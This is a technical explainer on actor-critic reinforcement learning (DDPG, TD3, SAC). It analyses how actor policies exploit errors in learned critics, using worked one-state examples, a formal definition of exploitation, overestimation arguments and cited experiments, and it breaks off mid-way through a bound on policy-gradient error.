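# How actor policies exploit errors in learned critics

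## How an actor learns from a critic

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided only by numerical rewards. Actor-critic methods use two neural networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward an action will bring in the long run. Training pushes the actor towards actions that the critic scores highly. These methods are common in robotics and simulated control, where an action is a set of continuous quantities such as the torques on a machine's joints. Their characteristic weakness is that the critic's estimates can be wrong, so the actor may learn to choose actions that the critic overrates.

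### Rewards, returns and the Q-function

At each time step, the agent observes a state $s$, which contains the information it needs to act, and takes an action $a$. The environment then returns a numerical reward $r$ and a new state $s'$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which *Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi, Moosavi and Ebrahimi, 2024) defines as a mapping from states to actions. In an actor-critic method, the actor is the policy. A deterministic actor, $\mu(s)$, gives one action for each state, while a stochastic actor, $\pi(a|s)$, gives a probability distribution from which the agent draws an action.

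The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards after discounting:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones. The code accompanying OpenAI's tutorial *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* sets $\gamma$ to 0.99 by default. At that value, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

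The Q-function $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\mu$ from then on. It is useful for improving $\mu$ because $a$ need not be the action $\mu$ would choose, so the function also gives the value of departing from current behaviour. In all but small problems, we don't know $Q^{\mu}$ exactly, so we approximate it with the critic, a neural network $Q_w(s,a)$ with weights $w$.

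An agent with a good critic and only a few discrete actions doesn't need an actor, because it can score every action and take the best. It can't do this when actions are continuous, and even a coarse grid of them can be large. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) consider an arm with seven joints. Allowing each joint only three settings already gives $3^7 = 2187$ actions, and the number grows exponentially with the number of joints. The agent could in principle run a numerical search over actions at every time step, but they judge this too slow with large networks. The actor replaces the search by mapping a state directly to an action, and it is trained to bring $Q_w(s,\mu(s))$ close to the maximum of $Q_w(s,a)$ over $a$.

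### Training the critic

One way to fit the critic would be to wait until an episode ends and add up the rewards. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait by using a relation, the Bellman equation, that the true Q-function satisfies at every step:

$$Q^{\mu}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big( r + \gamma\, Q^{\mu}(s',\mu(s')) \big)$$

The value of an action equals the reward it brings plus the discounted value of what the policy does next. Temporal-difference learning uses this sum as the critic's training target, with the critic's own estimate of the next value in place of the unknown $Q^{\mu}$. Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the critic estimates the value of the next state and action at 50. The target is then $1 + 0.99 \times 50 = 50.5$. If the critic's estimate for the current state and action was 48, the update moves it part of the way towards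 50.5. This target is called bootstrapped because it uses one estimate to train another. The target consists of observed reward alone only when the episode ends.

Two devices keep this procedure stable when the critic is a large network. The first is the replay buffer, a store of past transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ from which the algorithm draws random batches. Successive transitions in an episode are very similar, so drawing at random makes each batch more varied. Old transitions remain usable even though an earlier version of the actor produced them, because the Bellman equation holds for any first action. The actor computes the next action in the target afresh instead of taking it from the buffer, so the critic's targets change as the actor changes.

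The second device deals with the fact that the critic appears on both sides of its own training problem: each update to $w$ also shifts the target. Lillicrap and colleagues therefore keep a second copy of each network, the target networks, which the algorithm uses only for computing targets. After every update the weights $w'$ of the copy move a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the current weights:

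$$w' \leftarrow \tau w + (1-\tau)\, w'$$

At $\tau = 0.005$, a common setting, the target network needs about 140 updates to move halfway to a fixed network. The targets therefore change slowly, which brings the critic's task closer to ordinary regression. Lillicrap and colleagues needed target copies of both the actor and the critic to train without divergence, and without target networks their algorithm learned very poorly in many of the tasks.

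### The deterministic policy gradient

The actor's side of the method rests on a theorem. Let $\mu_{\theta}$ be a deterministic actor with weights $\theta$, and let $J(\theta)$ be its performance, the expected return from the start of the task. To improve the actor by gradient ascent one needs the derivative of $J$ with respect to $\theta$. Researchers had believed that for deterministic policies this gradient did not exist, or that one could obtain it only with a model of the environment. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that under mild smoothness conditions it does exist and has a simple form:

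$$\nabla_{\theta} J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big( \nabla_{\theta}\mu_{\theta}(s)\; \nabla_a Q^{\mu}(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_{\theta}(s)} \big)$$

The average runs over the states that the policy visits, with later visits discounted.

The formula applies the chain rule, since changing the weights changes the action, which changes the value. The second factor, $\nabla_a Q^{\mu}$, is the action-gradient. For the seven-jointed arm, it is a list of seven numbers, each giving the rate at which the value changes as one joint's torque increases. The first factor, $\nabla_{\theta}\mu_{\theta}(s)$, is the actor's Jacobian, a table of how strongly each weight affects each of the seven torques. Their product gives the direction to change each weight to raise the value in that state, and how fast the value would rise. These changes usually differ from state to state, and the expectation averages them.

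Silver and colleagues showed that the chain-rule update is exactly the gradient of performance. Surprisingly, it contains no derivative of the state distribution, even though changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits. Unlike the corresponding formula for stochastic policies, it also doesn't average over actions, so estimating it may take fewer samples when actions have many dimensions.

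In practice, the algorithm departs from the theorem in two ways. First, it takes states from a replay buffer, so they come from past and noisier behaviour. Silver and colleagues drop a term from the derivative in this case and argue that the approximation is reasonable. Second, and more important here, the theorem is about the true function $Q^{\mu}$, but the algorithm has only the critic $Q_w$, so it uses $\nabla_a Q_w$ instead. Silver and colleagues note that after this substitution the update may not point in a direction that improves true performance.

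### One training step of DDPG

Lillicrap and colleagues combined the deterministic policy gradient theorem with deep networks, a replay buffer and target networks to create the deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) algorithm. Each training step runs as follows.

1. The actor computes an action for the current state. The algorithm adds random noise, so that the agent tries actions near the ones it already favours, and the agent carries out the result.
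2. The environment returns a reward and a new state, and the transition $(s,a,r,s')$ goes into the replay buffer.
3. The algorithm draws a random batch of $N$ transitions from the buffer.
4. For each transition $i$ it computes the bootstrapped target $y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_{w'}(s'_i, \mu_{\theta'}(s'_i))$ from the two target networks.
5. It adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the average of $(Q_w(s_i,a_i) - y_i)^2$ over the batch.
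6. It adjusts the actor's weights along the average of $\nabla_{\theta}\mu_{\theta}(s_i)\,\nabla_a Q_w(s_i,a)$, with the action-gradient taken at $a = \mu_{\theta}(s_i)$.
7. It moves both target networks a fraction $\tau$ towards the current ones.

Steps 5 and 6 evaluate the critic at different actions. The critic's update uses the stored action $a_i$, which the agent took and for which a reward was recorded. The actor's update uses $\mu_{\theta}(s_i)$, the action the actor would take now. The buffer may hold nothing close to that action, in which case the critic's output is an extrapolation, and no recorded reward corrects an error in it before it affects the actor's update.

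In code, step 6 is short. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), which uses DDPG as its base algorithm, writes the actor's loss as the average of $-Q(s,\pi(s))$, where $\pi$ is the actor, and computes the gradient by backpropagating through the critic and actor as one combined network. OpenAI points out that the critic's weights are treated as constants during this step, so only the actor's weights change. The gradient passes back through the critic to its action input and from there into the actor.

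DDPG is still used. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which covers a simulated underwater vehicle that tracks pipelines, sets out the same four equations, with a single critic and $\tau = 0.005$. But the developers of a rival algorithm called DDPG extremely brittle and sensitive to its settings, and in their tests it made no progress on simulated four-legged and humanoid walkers. Two successors from 2018 have largely replaced it as the usual baselines.

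### TD3 and SAC

The first successor is TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), which *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced by making three changes to DDPG. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the bootstrapped target, which limits overestimation. With delayed actor updates, it updates the actor and the target networks only once for every $d$ critic updates ($d = 2$ in the published experiments), so that the critics' error can shrink before the actor changes. With target policy smoothing, it adds a little clipped random noise to the next action in the target so that similar actions receive similar values. The actor's own step is the same as in DDPG, and follows the action-gradient of the first critic alone. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this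 step as the core idea of both algorithms.

The rival mentioned above is SAC, from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, which trains a stochastic actor to achieve both high value and high entropy, entropy being a measure of how spread out the actor's choices are. It might seem that a random action leaves nothing to differentiate. SAC gets round this by writing the action as a function $a = f_{\theta}(\epsilon; s)$ of the state and a separate random input $\epsilon$. Once $\epsilon$ has a value, the action depends smoothly on the weights, and the chain rule applies as before:

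$$\nabla_{\theta}\, Q_w(s, f_{\theta}(\epsilon;s)) = \nabla_{\theta} f_{\theta}(\epsilon;s)\; \nabla_a Q_w(s,a)\big|_{a=f_{\theta}(\epsilon;s)}$$

The full update adds entropy terms. Haarnoja and colleagues could have used the likelihood-ratio estimator, which weights sampled actions by their values and does not require the critic's action-gradient. They chose to differentiate through the critic because that gives a gradient estimate with lower variance. SAC's actor therefore depends on the action-gradient, as DDPG's does, but evaluates it at a range of sampled actions instead of a single one.

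SAC also trains two critics, and uses the lower of their estimates to update the actor as well as to train the critics. *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists TD3 and SAC among the most popular actor-critic algorithms. It says that this conservative estimate, together with the noise in the next action and the slowly moving target networks, reduces the risk that either network overfits to approximation errors.

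### A critic with one error

A problem small enough to work by hand makes the danger concrete. There is one state, and an action is a single number $a$ between $-1$ and $1$. In the simplest reading the task ends after one action, so that value and expected reward are the same thing. The true value is

$$Q(a) = 1 - a^2,$$

a smooth hill with its top at $a = 0$, where the value is 1. The learned critic has this hill right but adds a narrow bump of error centred on 0.8:

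$$\hat{Q}(a) = 1 - a^2 + \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-0.8)^2}{2 \times 0.05^2}\right)$$

This critic is good by most standards. Its error is below 0.01 over about 85 per cent of the range of actions and averages about 0.06 over the whole range.

With one state, the actor is a single adjustable number, the action itself. Its Jacobian is therefore 1, and each update adds the step size times the critic's slope to the action. If the actor outputs 0.5, the bump is too far away to matter, and the critic's slope there is $-1$, the same as the true slope. With a step size of 0.1, the actor moves to 0.4, and further steps bring it towards 0, the best action.

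The critic's highest point lies elsewhere. At a maximum the slope of $\hat{Q}$ must be zero, which requires

$$-2a - \frac{a-0.8}{0.05^2}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-0.8)^2}{2\times 0.05^2}\right) = 0.$$

Near the top of the bump the exponential is almost 1, so substituting $a = 0.8 - \delta$ into the condition gives roughly $400\,\delta = 2(0.8-\delta)$. The solution is $\delta \approx 0.004$, or $a \approx 0.796$. The peak is slightly to the left of the bump's centre because the true hill slopes downward. There, the hill contributes 0.366 and the bump 0.997.

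| Action | True value | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.7 | 0.510 | 0.645 |
| 0.796 | 0.366 | 1.363 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.325 |

An actor that maximized this critic perfectly would choose $a = 0.796$. The critic's estimate for that action is about 1.36, which is more than any action in the problem can give. The actor would receive about 0.37, while $a = 0$ would have given it 1.

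## What it means to exploit a critic's error

The harm done by the bump in the one-state problem depends on where the actor starts. An actor that starts at 0.5 climbs to the best action without reaching the bump. At 0.7, the critic's estimate slopes up towards the bump, and an actor that starts there and takes small steps ends at 0.796. Along the way, the critic's estimate rises by 0.718 while the true value falls by 0.144. The critic and its average error are the same in both runs, so neither can explain the difference. A definition of exploitation therefore has to compare how a change in the actor affects the estimate with how it affects the true value.

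### The definition

Suppose training changes the actor from $\mu$ to $\mu'$. The estimated and true gains, averaged over states, are

$$\Delta_{\text{est}} = \mathbb{E}_s\big(Q_w(s,\mu'(s)) - Q_w(s,\mu(s))\big), \qquad \Delta_{\text{true}} = \mathbb{E}_s\big(Q^{\mu}(s,\mu'(s)) - Q^{\mu}(s,\mu(s))\big).$$

The change exploits the critic if $\Delta_{\text{est}}$ is positive and larger than $\Delta_{\text{true}}$. Writing $e(s,a) = Q_w(s,a) - Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ for the critic's error, the excess is

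$$\Delta_{\text{est}} - \Delta_{\text{true}} = \mathbb{E}_s\big(e(s,\mu'(s)) - e(s,\mu(s))\big),$$

which is the growth in error between the old actor's actions and the new one's. In the run from 0.7 it is $0.718 + 0.144 = 0.862$. Exploitation need not make the actor worse. If the estimate rises by 3 and the true value by 1, the actor has improved, and 2 of the apparent gain is error.

Any single update might meet this condition by luck, but actor training makes it likely because the actor follows $\Delta_{\text{est}}$, the sum of true gain and growth in error, and nothing in the update separates the two.

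The size of a critic's error limits how much an actor can gain from exploiting it. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) proves a bound for an actor trained in stages against a frozen critic, with a penalty at each stage for moving away from the previous actor. If the critic's average error is at most $\epsilon$ in magnitude for every policy the actor passes through, true value improves by at least the total of the penalties, minus $2\epsilon$ and any shortfall in the optimization. The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which the error is $-\epsilon$ at the first policy and $+\epsilon$ at the last. Because $\epsilon$ depends on the error at these policies, it can be much larger than the critic's average error over all actions. For the one-state critic, the error is about 1 at the top of the bump, far above that average.

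In tasks with many steps, the critic's error behaves like an extra reward. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, study offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset and collects no new experience. They write $\varepsilon(s,a)$ for the amount by which the critic misses the Bellman equation at each state and action, and assume for simplicity that it is the same for every policy. The critic's estimate for a policy $\mu$ is then

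$$Q_w(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

where the states and actions in the sum are those that follow from taking $a$ in $s$ and then acting by $\mu$. The second term has the form of a Q-function with $\varepsilon$ in place of the reward. An actor that maximizes this critic seeks out large values of $\varepsilon$ just as it seeks out reward.

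### Overestimation is neither necessary nor sufficient

If a critic overrates every action by 10, its error is the same before and after any change in the actor, so the excess is zero. Its action-gradients are also correct, so an actor trained on it learns exactly what it would have learned from the true values. If the overestimate varied between states but not between actions, each state's action-gradient would still be correct. However, an action that leads to a more overrated state would come to look better than it is, because the critic learns from bootstrapped targets.

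An actor can exploit a critic's errors even when the critic underestimates every action. Subtracting 2 from the bumpy critic of the one-state problem gives a critic that underestimates every action by at least 1. Its slopes are unchanged, so an actor that starts at 0.7 still climbs to 0.796. The critic's estimate rises by 0.718, but the true value falls by 0.144.

Such critics matter in practice because TD3 uses the lower of two estimates, which tends to push values down. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (Saglam, Duran and colleagues, 2021) compared TD3's estimates with measured returns on several simulated control tasks. The estimates began too high and later fell clearly below the true values. An actor can still exploit a critic whose estimates are too low on average, because the critic may rank nearby actions incorrectly.

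Underestimation can also lead the actor away from a good action. Suppose action A is worth 10 and action B is worth 8, but the critic rates A at 7 and B at 8. An actor that moves from A to B gains 1 by the critic's estimate but loses 2 in true value. The definition counts this as exploitation, even though the critic overrates neither action. An actor that starts at B and stays there because the critic rates A lower misses an improvement, but this is not exploitation because the actor has made no change that the critic overvalued.

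Overestimation is still a useful warning sign. The deep Q-network (DQN) handles discrete actions without a separate actor by taking whichever action it scores highest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports that DQN's estimates on six Atari games ended well above the return its policy earned. In the two games with the most extreme estimates, scores fell as the estimates rose. Overestimating every action by the same amount would not change which one DQN chose, so the errors probably affected how it ranked actions, although the timing alone doesn't prove this.

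### The upward bias of a noisy maximum

Suppose ten actions are all worth 0 and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* attributes Q-learning's poor performance in some random environments to this effect, because the algorithm uses the maximum estimated value in place of the value of the best action. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) also uses the case of equally good actions to introduce this bias.

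Maximization bias overlaps with exploitation, but it is an average over the random errors a critic might have had, while exploitation concerns the actual errors of one critic. In the example, moving from an arbitrary action to the top-scoring one raises the estimate by 1.54 on average but doesn't change the true value, which is exploitation without any loss of performance. Exploitation also doesn't require random noise or full maximization, since a critic that always overrates the same action can mislead an actor that only takes small steps towards it.

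The two also respond differently to remedies. Van Hasselt's double estimator picks an action with one set of estimates and scores it with another. In the ten-action example the second score is 0 on average, which removes the upward bias, though in other cases the double estimator can come out too low. But the choice of action still depends on the errors in the first set, so if the ten actions had differed slightly in value, the agent could still have picked a poor one, with a less inflated estimate of its value.

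### Failures with an accurate critic

An actor can also stop at a local optimum of the true value. Suppose the true value has a hill of height 1 at $a=-0.5$ and another of height 2 at $a=0.5$, and the critic reproduces both exactly. An actor that starts at $a=-0.8$ climbs the lower hill and stays there. It performs poorly, but its estimated value of 1 is correct, and its last moves raised the estimate and the true value equally.

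Restarting the actor while keeping the critic can help reveal whether the actor is stuck. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024), agents performed worse when the number of training updates per environment step rose from 8 to 32, even with an architecture meant to stop the critic's values from diverging. Restarting only the actor recovered a meaningful part of the lost performance, and restarting the critic as well improved it somewhat further. This suggests that value divergence was not the only problem. It doesn't show that the old actors were at genuine local optima, because a fresh actor might also start out of reach of a critic error that had trapped the old one.

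An actor's mistakes don't always come from following its critic. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examines agents in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. When the coin was elsewhere in test levels, the actor still ran as far right as it could, even past the end wall where that was possible. The critic, which in this method scores states, gave its highest values to states in which the agent was touching the wall before passing it. Both networks had generalized badly, but the actor wasn't heading for the states that the critic overrated.

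A misspecified reward can cause bad behaviour even when the critic is accurate. For example, a simulated walker rewarded for the forward speed of its torso might learn to throw itself forwards and crash. If the critic predicted the resulting return correctly, $\Delta_{\text{est}}$ equals $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and there is no critic exploitation. To check this, one can run the actor and add up the rewards. If the total matches the estimate and the behaviour is still unwelcome, a better critic won't help. A system can have both a misspecified reward and an exploited critic, and the two are harder to tell apart when the reward is itself a learned model.

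### Why a learned gradient leads to overestimation

Taking a maximum over noisy estimates obviously favours high errors. An actor that takes one small gradient step never computes a maximum, so it is less clear that it should do the same. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that it does, by comparing two updates from the same starting weights. One follows the critic's gradient and gives the actor $\mu_{\text{learned}}$. The other, which no algorithm could carry out, follows the gradient of the true function $Q^{\mu}$ and gives $\mu_{\text{true}}$. Both steps have the same length. With all averages taken over the states that the current actor visits, the argument runs:

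1. If the step is small enough, the critic scores the learned step at least as high as the true-gradient step: $\mathbb{E}\,Q_w(s,\mu_{\text{learned}}(s)) \ge \mathbb{E}\,Q_w(s,\mu_{\text{true}}(s))$.
2. If the step is small enough, the true-gradient step is worth at least as much as the learned step: $\mathbb{E}\,Q^{\mu}(s,\mu_{\text{true}}(s)) \ge \mathbb{E}\,Q^{\mu}(s,\mu_{\text{learned}}(s))$.
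3. The critic's estimate is not too low at the true-gradient step: $\mathbb{E}\,Q_w(s,\mu_{\text{true}}(s)) \ge \mathbb{E}\,Q^{\mu}(s,\mu_{\text{true}}(s))$.
4. Therefore the critic overestimates the updated actor, or at best gets it right: $\mathbb{E}\,Q_w(s,\mu_{\text{learned}}(s)) \ge \mathbb{E}\,Q^{\mu}(s,\mu_{\text{learned}}(s))$.

Suppose an actor has two weights, and the true value rises at a rate of 1 along the first and doesn't change along the second. The critic has the correct value at the start and the correct slope along the first weight, but wrongly has a slope of 2 along the second. Each step has length 0.1. A step along the critic's gradient moves mostly along the second weight, so it raises the estimate by 0.224 and the true value by only 0.045. A step along the true gradient raises both by 0.1. The chain of inequalities is then $0.224 \ge 0.1 \ge 0.1 \ge 0.045$, and the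 critic overrates the updated actor by 0.179.

An error in the critic's slope in some direction is enough to produce this effect, even if the critic is not too high on average, because the actor then moves in that direction. The size of the effect depends on the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, the two steps coincide and the first two inequalities become equalities. *Edge Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Sinigaglia, Turcato and colleagues, 2024) cites the argument as an analytical demonstration of overestimation bias in actor-critic methods. That description is fair, but the result holds only under certain conditions, each of which can fail.

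### Testing the premises

A gradient gives the best direction only near the current point. At $a = 0.7$ in the one-state problem, a step of 0.01 takes the learned update to 0.71 and the true-gradient update to 0.69. The critic scores the learned update higher, at 0.694 against 0.613, as the argument requires. A step of 0.3 takes the two updates to 1.0 and 0.4. The learned update jumps over the bump, and the critic scores it at almost 0, against 0.84 for the true-gradient update. Fujimoto and colleagues show that a small enough step exists, but not how small it must be, and real training has no check that its steps are small enough.

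The first two inequalities assume steps of equal length. Ordinary gradient steps are longer where the slope is steeper, which can break either inequality. Suppose the critic's slope has the right direction but half the true steepness. The true-gradient step is then twice as long as the learned step and raises the critic's estimate by more. If the critic's slope is instead twice as steep as the true slope, the learned step is longer and gains more true value.

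The paper's supplement handles steps of unequal length by imposing a stronger condition on the critic. Averaged over states, the estimate must equal the true value for every actor within a short distance along the direction of the true update. The estimate then rises at the correct rate in that direction, so its steepest rise in any direction must be at least as fast, which leads to overestimation. The two-weight critic meets this condition. With a step size of 0.1 and no adjustment for length, the learned update raises the estimate by 0.5 and the true value by 0.1. The critic therefore overestimates the new actor's value by 0.4, even though the actor improves as much as it would have with the true-gradient update.

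**The starting condition.** Without the requirement that the estimate is not too low, the conclusion fails. Lower the two-weight critic by 1 everywhere, and it underestimates every nearby actor, including the updated one. A newly initialized critic with outputs near zero would violate the condition in any task with large positive returns. Something does survive, however. Combining the first two inequalities gives

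$$\mathbb{E}\,e(s,\mu_{\text{learned}}(s)) \ge \mathbb{E}\,e(s,\mu_{\text{true}}(s)),$$

whatever the critic's overall level. A small learned step always ends at an error at least as high as that of a true-gradient step of equal length. This still falls short of exploitation as defined above, which compares the new actor with the old one. If the critic is merely too shallow, a step along its gradient gains more true value than the critic predicts, and the error falls.

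Saglam and colleagues use the same argument to compare two critics but omit its condition on the starting scores. They reason that because the actor climbs the first critic's gradient, a small enough step must leave it with a higher score from the first critic than from the second. This doesn't follow, because a tiny step could not reverse the order if the second critic's score started 5 points higher. Their measurements of TD3's underestimation don't depend on this reasoning.

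The conclusion holds on average over states, so the critic may still underestimate the updated actor in many individual states. The argument also requires the same distribution of states throughout. DDPG draws states from a replay buffer, so the argument applies to it if the true-gradient step and all the inequalities also use buffer states. The true-gradient step then maximizes average value over old states, which may not be the fastest way to improve the actor's return.

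The "true value" here, $Q^{\mu}$, is the value of taking the new action once and then returning to the old actor. An agent that uses the new actor throughout collects the gain at every step, so at $\gamma = 0.99$, an advantage of 0.01 in every state adds about 1 to the return. An estimate can therefore exceed $Q^{\mu}$ and still be lower than the return the new actor earns. For this reason, the argument alone doesn't predict whether a critic's estimates will be above or below the returns measured in an experiment.

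### The DDPG measurement

Fujimoto and colleagues ran that comparison on DDPG, which they trained for a million time steps on each of two simulated tasks, the one-legged Hopper-v1 and the two-legged Walker2d-v1. At intervals they averaged the critic's estimate over 10,000 states. They measured the true value by running the current actor for 1,000 episodes from states in the replay buffer and averaging the discounted returns. DDPG's estimates were clearly too high on both tasks. Training the critic on the lower of two estimates greatly reduced the gap.

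This shows that the bias occurs in practice and is large enough to see. It doesn't establish the cause, since the error might have been just as large at actions the actor didn't choose. A second experiment, on Hopper-v1, suggests that the actor is the cause. Without target networks, the value estimates were volatile but converged when the policy was fixed, and diverged wildly when the policy kept learning from the critic.

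### Separating exploitation from plain inaccuracy

The critic's training loss is a poor measure of how accurately it evaluates the current policy. *Explaining Off-Policy Actor-Critic From A Bias-Variance Perspective* (2021) splits the evaluation error into the Bellman error, a bias from the mismatch between the current policy and the ones that collected the data, and the variance from sampling. Fitting the critic to its targets controls only the Bellman error. Held-out data help detect overfitting, and *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (2024) uses a small validation buffer to adjust how pessimistic the critic is. But held-out transitions contain only actions that earlier policies took.

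Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, measured what such data miss. They trained TD3 to make a simulated dog walk and set aside 5 per cent of transitions for validation. At regular intervals they computed the critic's loss on this set. They also reset the simulator to each validation state, took the current actor's action, and computed the loss on the resulting transition. The loss was higher on the validation set than on the training data, and higher again at the actor's own actions. The gap between training and validation loss is ordinary overfitting. The further increase occurs at the same validation states, so it must come from the change of action.

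This still leaves two explanations. The actor may have moved to certain actions because the critic overrated them, or it may have moved to unfamiliar actions, where any critic would do badly. The loss can't be used to distinguish these, because squaring the error removes its sign. Voelcker and colleagues mainly argue for the second explanation, that the critic generalizes badly to actions the data don't cover. They add the first as a conjecture, and call the actor's search for overestimated values "quasi adversarial". A sharper test would compare the signed error at the actor's actions with the signed error at random actions equally far from the data.

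In a related test, they replaced 5 per cent of each training batch with transitions that a learned model of the environment generated at the actor's own actions. The second gap closed and the early overestimation disappeared. Model data at random actions did not help, and performance fell to about the level of training without model data. The critic therefore needed correcting at the actions the actor was choosing. This fits exploitation well, but the critic would need the same correction if the actor had merely moved to actions unfamiliar to the critic.

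Scoring the actor with a second critic, one it was not trained on, helps show whether the actor is exploiting the first critic's errors or has merely reached unfamiliar actions. If the actions are merely unfamiliar, the second critic should also be inaccurate, but it has no particular reason to overestimate their value. If the actor has been exploiting the first critic's errors, the first critic should overestimate the value of its actions and the second should not. Similarly, training error makes a model look more accurate than it is, which is why models are evaluated on separate test data.

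Brandfonbrener and colleagues made this comparison on a dataset from a simulated running robot. They followed 1,000 stored state-action pairs through training and estimated each pair's true value from three rollouts of the current policy. The critic used to train the actor overestimated these values. Critics trained from scratch on separate data didn't show the same bias, although their squared error tended to grow as the policy moved away from the data.

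The overestimates appeared at stored actions, for which the dataset held real rewards. Errors at the actor's chosen actions had presumably spread to them through the bootstrapped targets, so after long training even the stored actions are not a reliable baseline. The second critic also has to be independent of the first. TD3's two critics are not, because they share a replay buffer and their targets depend on each other, as Fujimoto and colleagues point out. Even separately trained critics can share an error if their datasets lack the same actions. So a low score from an independent critic is good evidence that the actor has exploited the first one, but a high score from both is weaker evidence that it hasn't.

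## Why accurate values do not give accurate action-gradients

The actor's update uses only the critic's action-gradient, but the critic is trained to fit values, and its loss has no term for the gradient. A critic can therefore reach a very low loss and still have an action-gradient that points in the wrong direction.

### A small ripple in the critic

The one-state problem shows how far apart the two kinds of accuracy can be. The true value is again $1 - a^2$, but a ripple over the whole range of actions now replaces the bump:

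$$\hat{Q}(a) = 1 - a^2 + 0.01 \sin(500a)$$

The error in value never exceeds 0.01 in magnitude, but its derivative, $5\cos(500a)$, is the error in slope and reaches 5. The true slope, $-2a$, never exceeds 2 in magnitude. One wave of the ripple is about 0.0126 wide, and over that width the critic's slope swings from strongly positive to strongly negative.

| Action | True value | Critic's estimate | True slope | Critic's slope |
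|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.740 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.502 | 0.748 | 0.745 | −1.00 | 3.73 |
| 0.504 | 0.746 | 0.752 | −1.01 | 2.90 |
| 0.506 | 0.744 | 0.754 | −1.01 | −1.52 |
| 0.508 | 0.742 | 0.746 | −1.02 | −5.48 |

An actor at 0.5 should move left. The critic's slope there is slightly positive, so an actor that takes very small steps moves right and stops at the nearest crest, at about 0.505. The estimate rises by 0.014 while the true value falls by 0.005. This is exploitation by the definition in the previous section, but the effect is tiny. The critic's error is at most 0.01 at any action, so the estimated gain can't exceed the true gain by more than 0.02. The actor loses more by missing the best action, which is worth about 0.26 more than the one where it stopped.

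Accurate values thus limit the harm an update can do but do not ensure that it helps. *Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, 2026) proves such a limit for actors like SAC's, whose value includes an entropy bonus. If the critic is within $\epsilon_Q$ of the true value at every state and action, and the update lowers the actor's objective under the critic by at most $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ in any state, then the true value of any state falls by at most $(2\epsilon_Q + \epsilon_{\text{opt}})/(1-\gamma)$. The proof does not use slopes. The bound does not guarantee improvement, and with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon_Q = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_{\text{opt}} = 0$, it still allows a fall of 2.

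What links values to slopes is smoothness. If the error $e$ is at most $\epsilon$ in magnitude and its second derivative at most $M$, comparing the error a distance $h$ to either side of an action gives

$$|e'(a)| \le \frac{\epsilon}{h} + \frac{Mh}{2}.$$

Minimizing the right-hand side over $h$ gives $\sqrt{2\epsilon M}$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 2$, the slope is off by at most 0.2. For the ripple, $M$ is 2500 and the bound rises to about 7. Ordinary critic training controls $\epsilon$, at least where there are data, but does not constrain $M$, which depends on the network. In *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, D'Oro and Jaskowski (2020) describe this training as relying on "hazy smoothness assumptions".

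### What the data leave open

A critic can fit every value in its dataset and still have the wrong action-gradients, because the dataset is finite. *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2024) illustrates this by fitting two curves to the same samples of the function $1/(25x^2+1)$. Both curves pass through every sample, so their error on the samples is zero, yet their slopes there can differ from each other and from the true slope.

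When states are continuous, the agent seldom visits the same state twice, so the replay buffer typically holds one action for each state and no direct comparison between two actions in it. The critic's slope with respect to the action therefore comes from how the network generalizes across similar states in which the agent acted differently. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) shows a critic learned on a toy task with a discrete reward, where the value estimates vary irregularly across actions and the action-gradients are noisy. *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (2025) raises the concern that an aggressive actor might exploit the large false slopes that result.

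### A bound on the policy-gradient error

D'Oro and Jaskowski work out how slope errors affect the actor. Let $\nabla_\theta J$ be the true policy gradient and $\hat{\nabla}_\theta J$ the one computed from the critic. Their Proposition 3.1 states that

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta J - \hat{\nabla}_\theta J\big\| \;\le\; \frac{L}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big\|\nabla_a Q^{\mu}(s,a) - \nabla_a Q_w(s,a)\Big\|_{a=\mu(s)}$$

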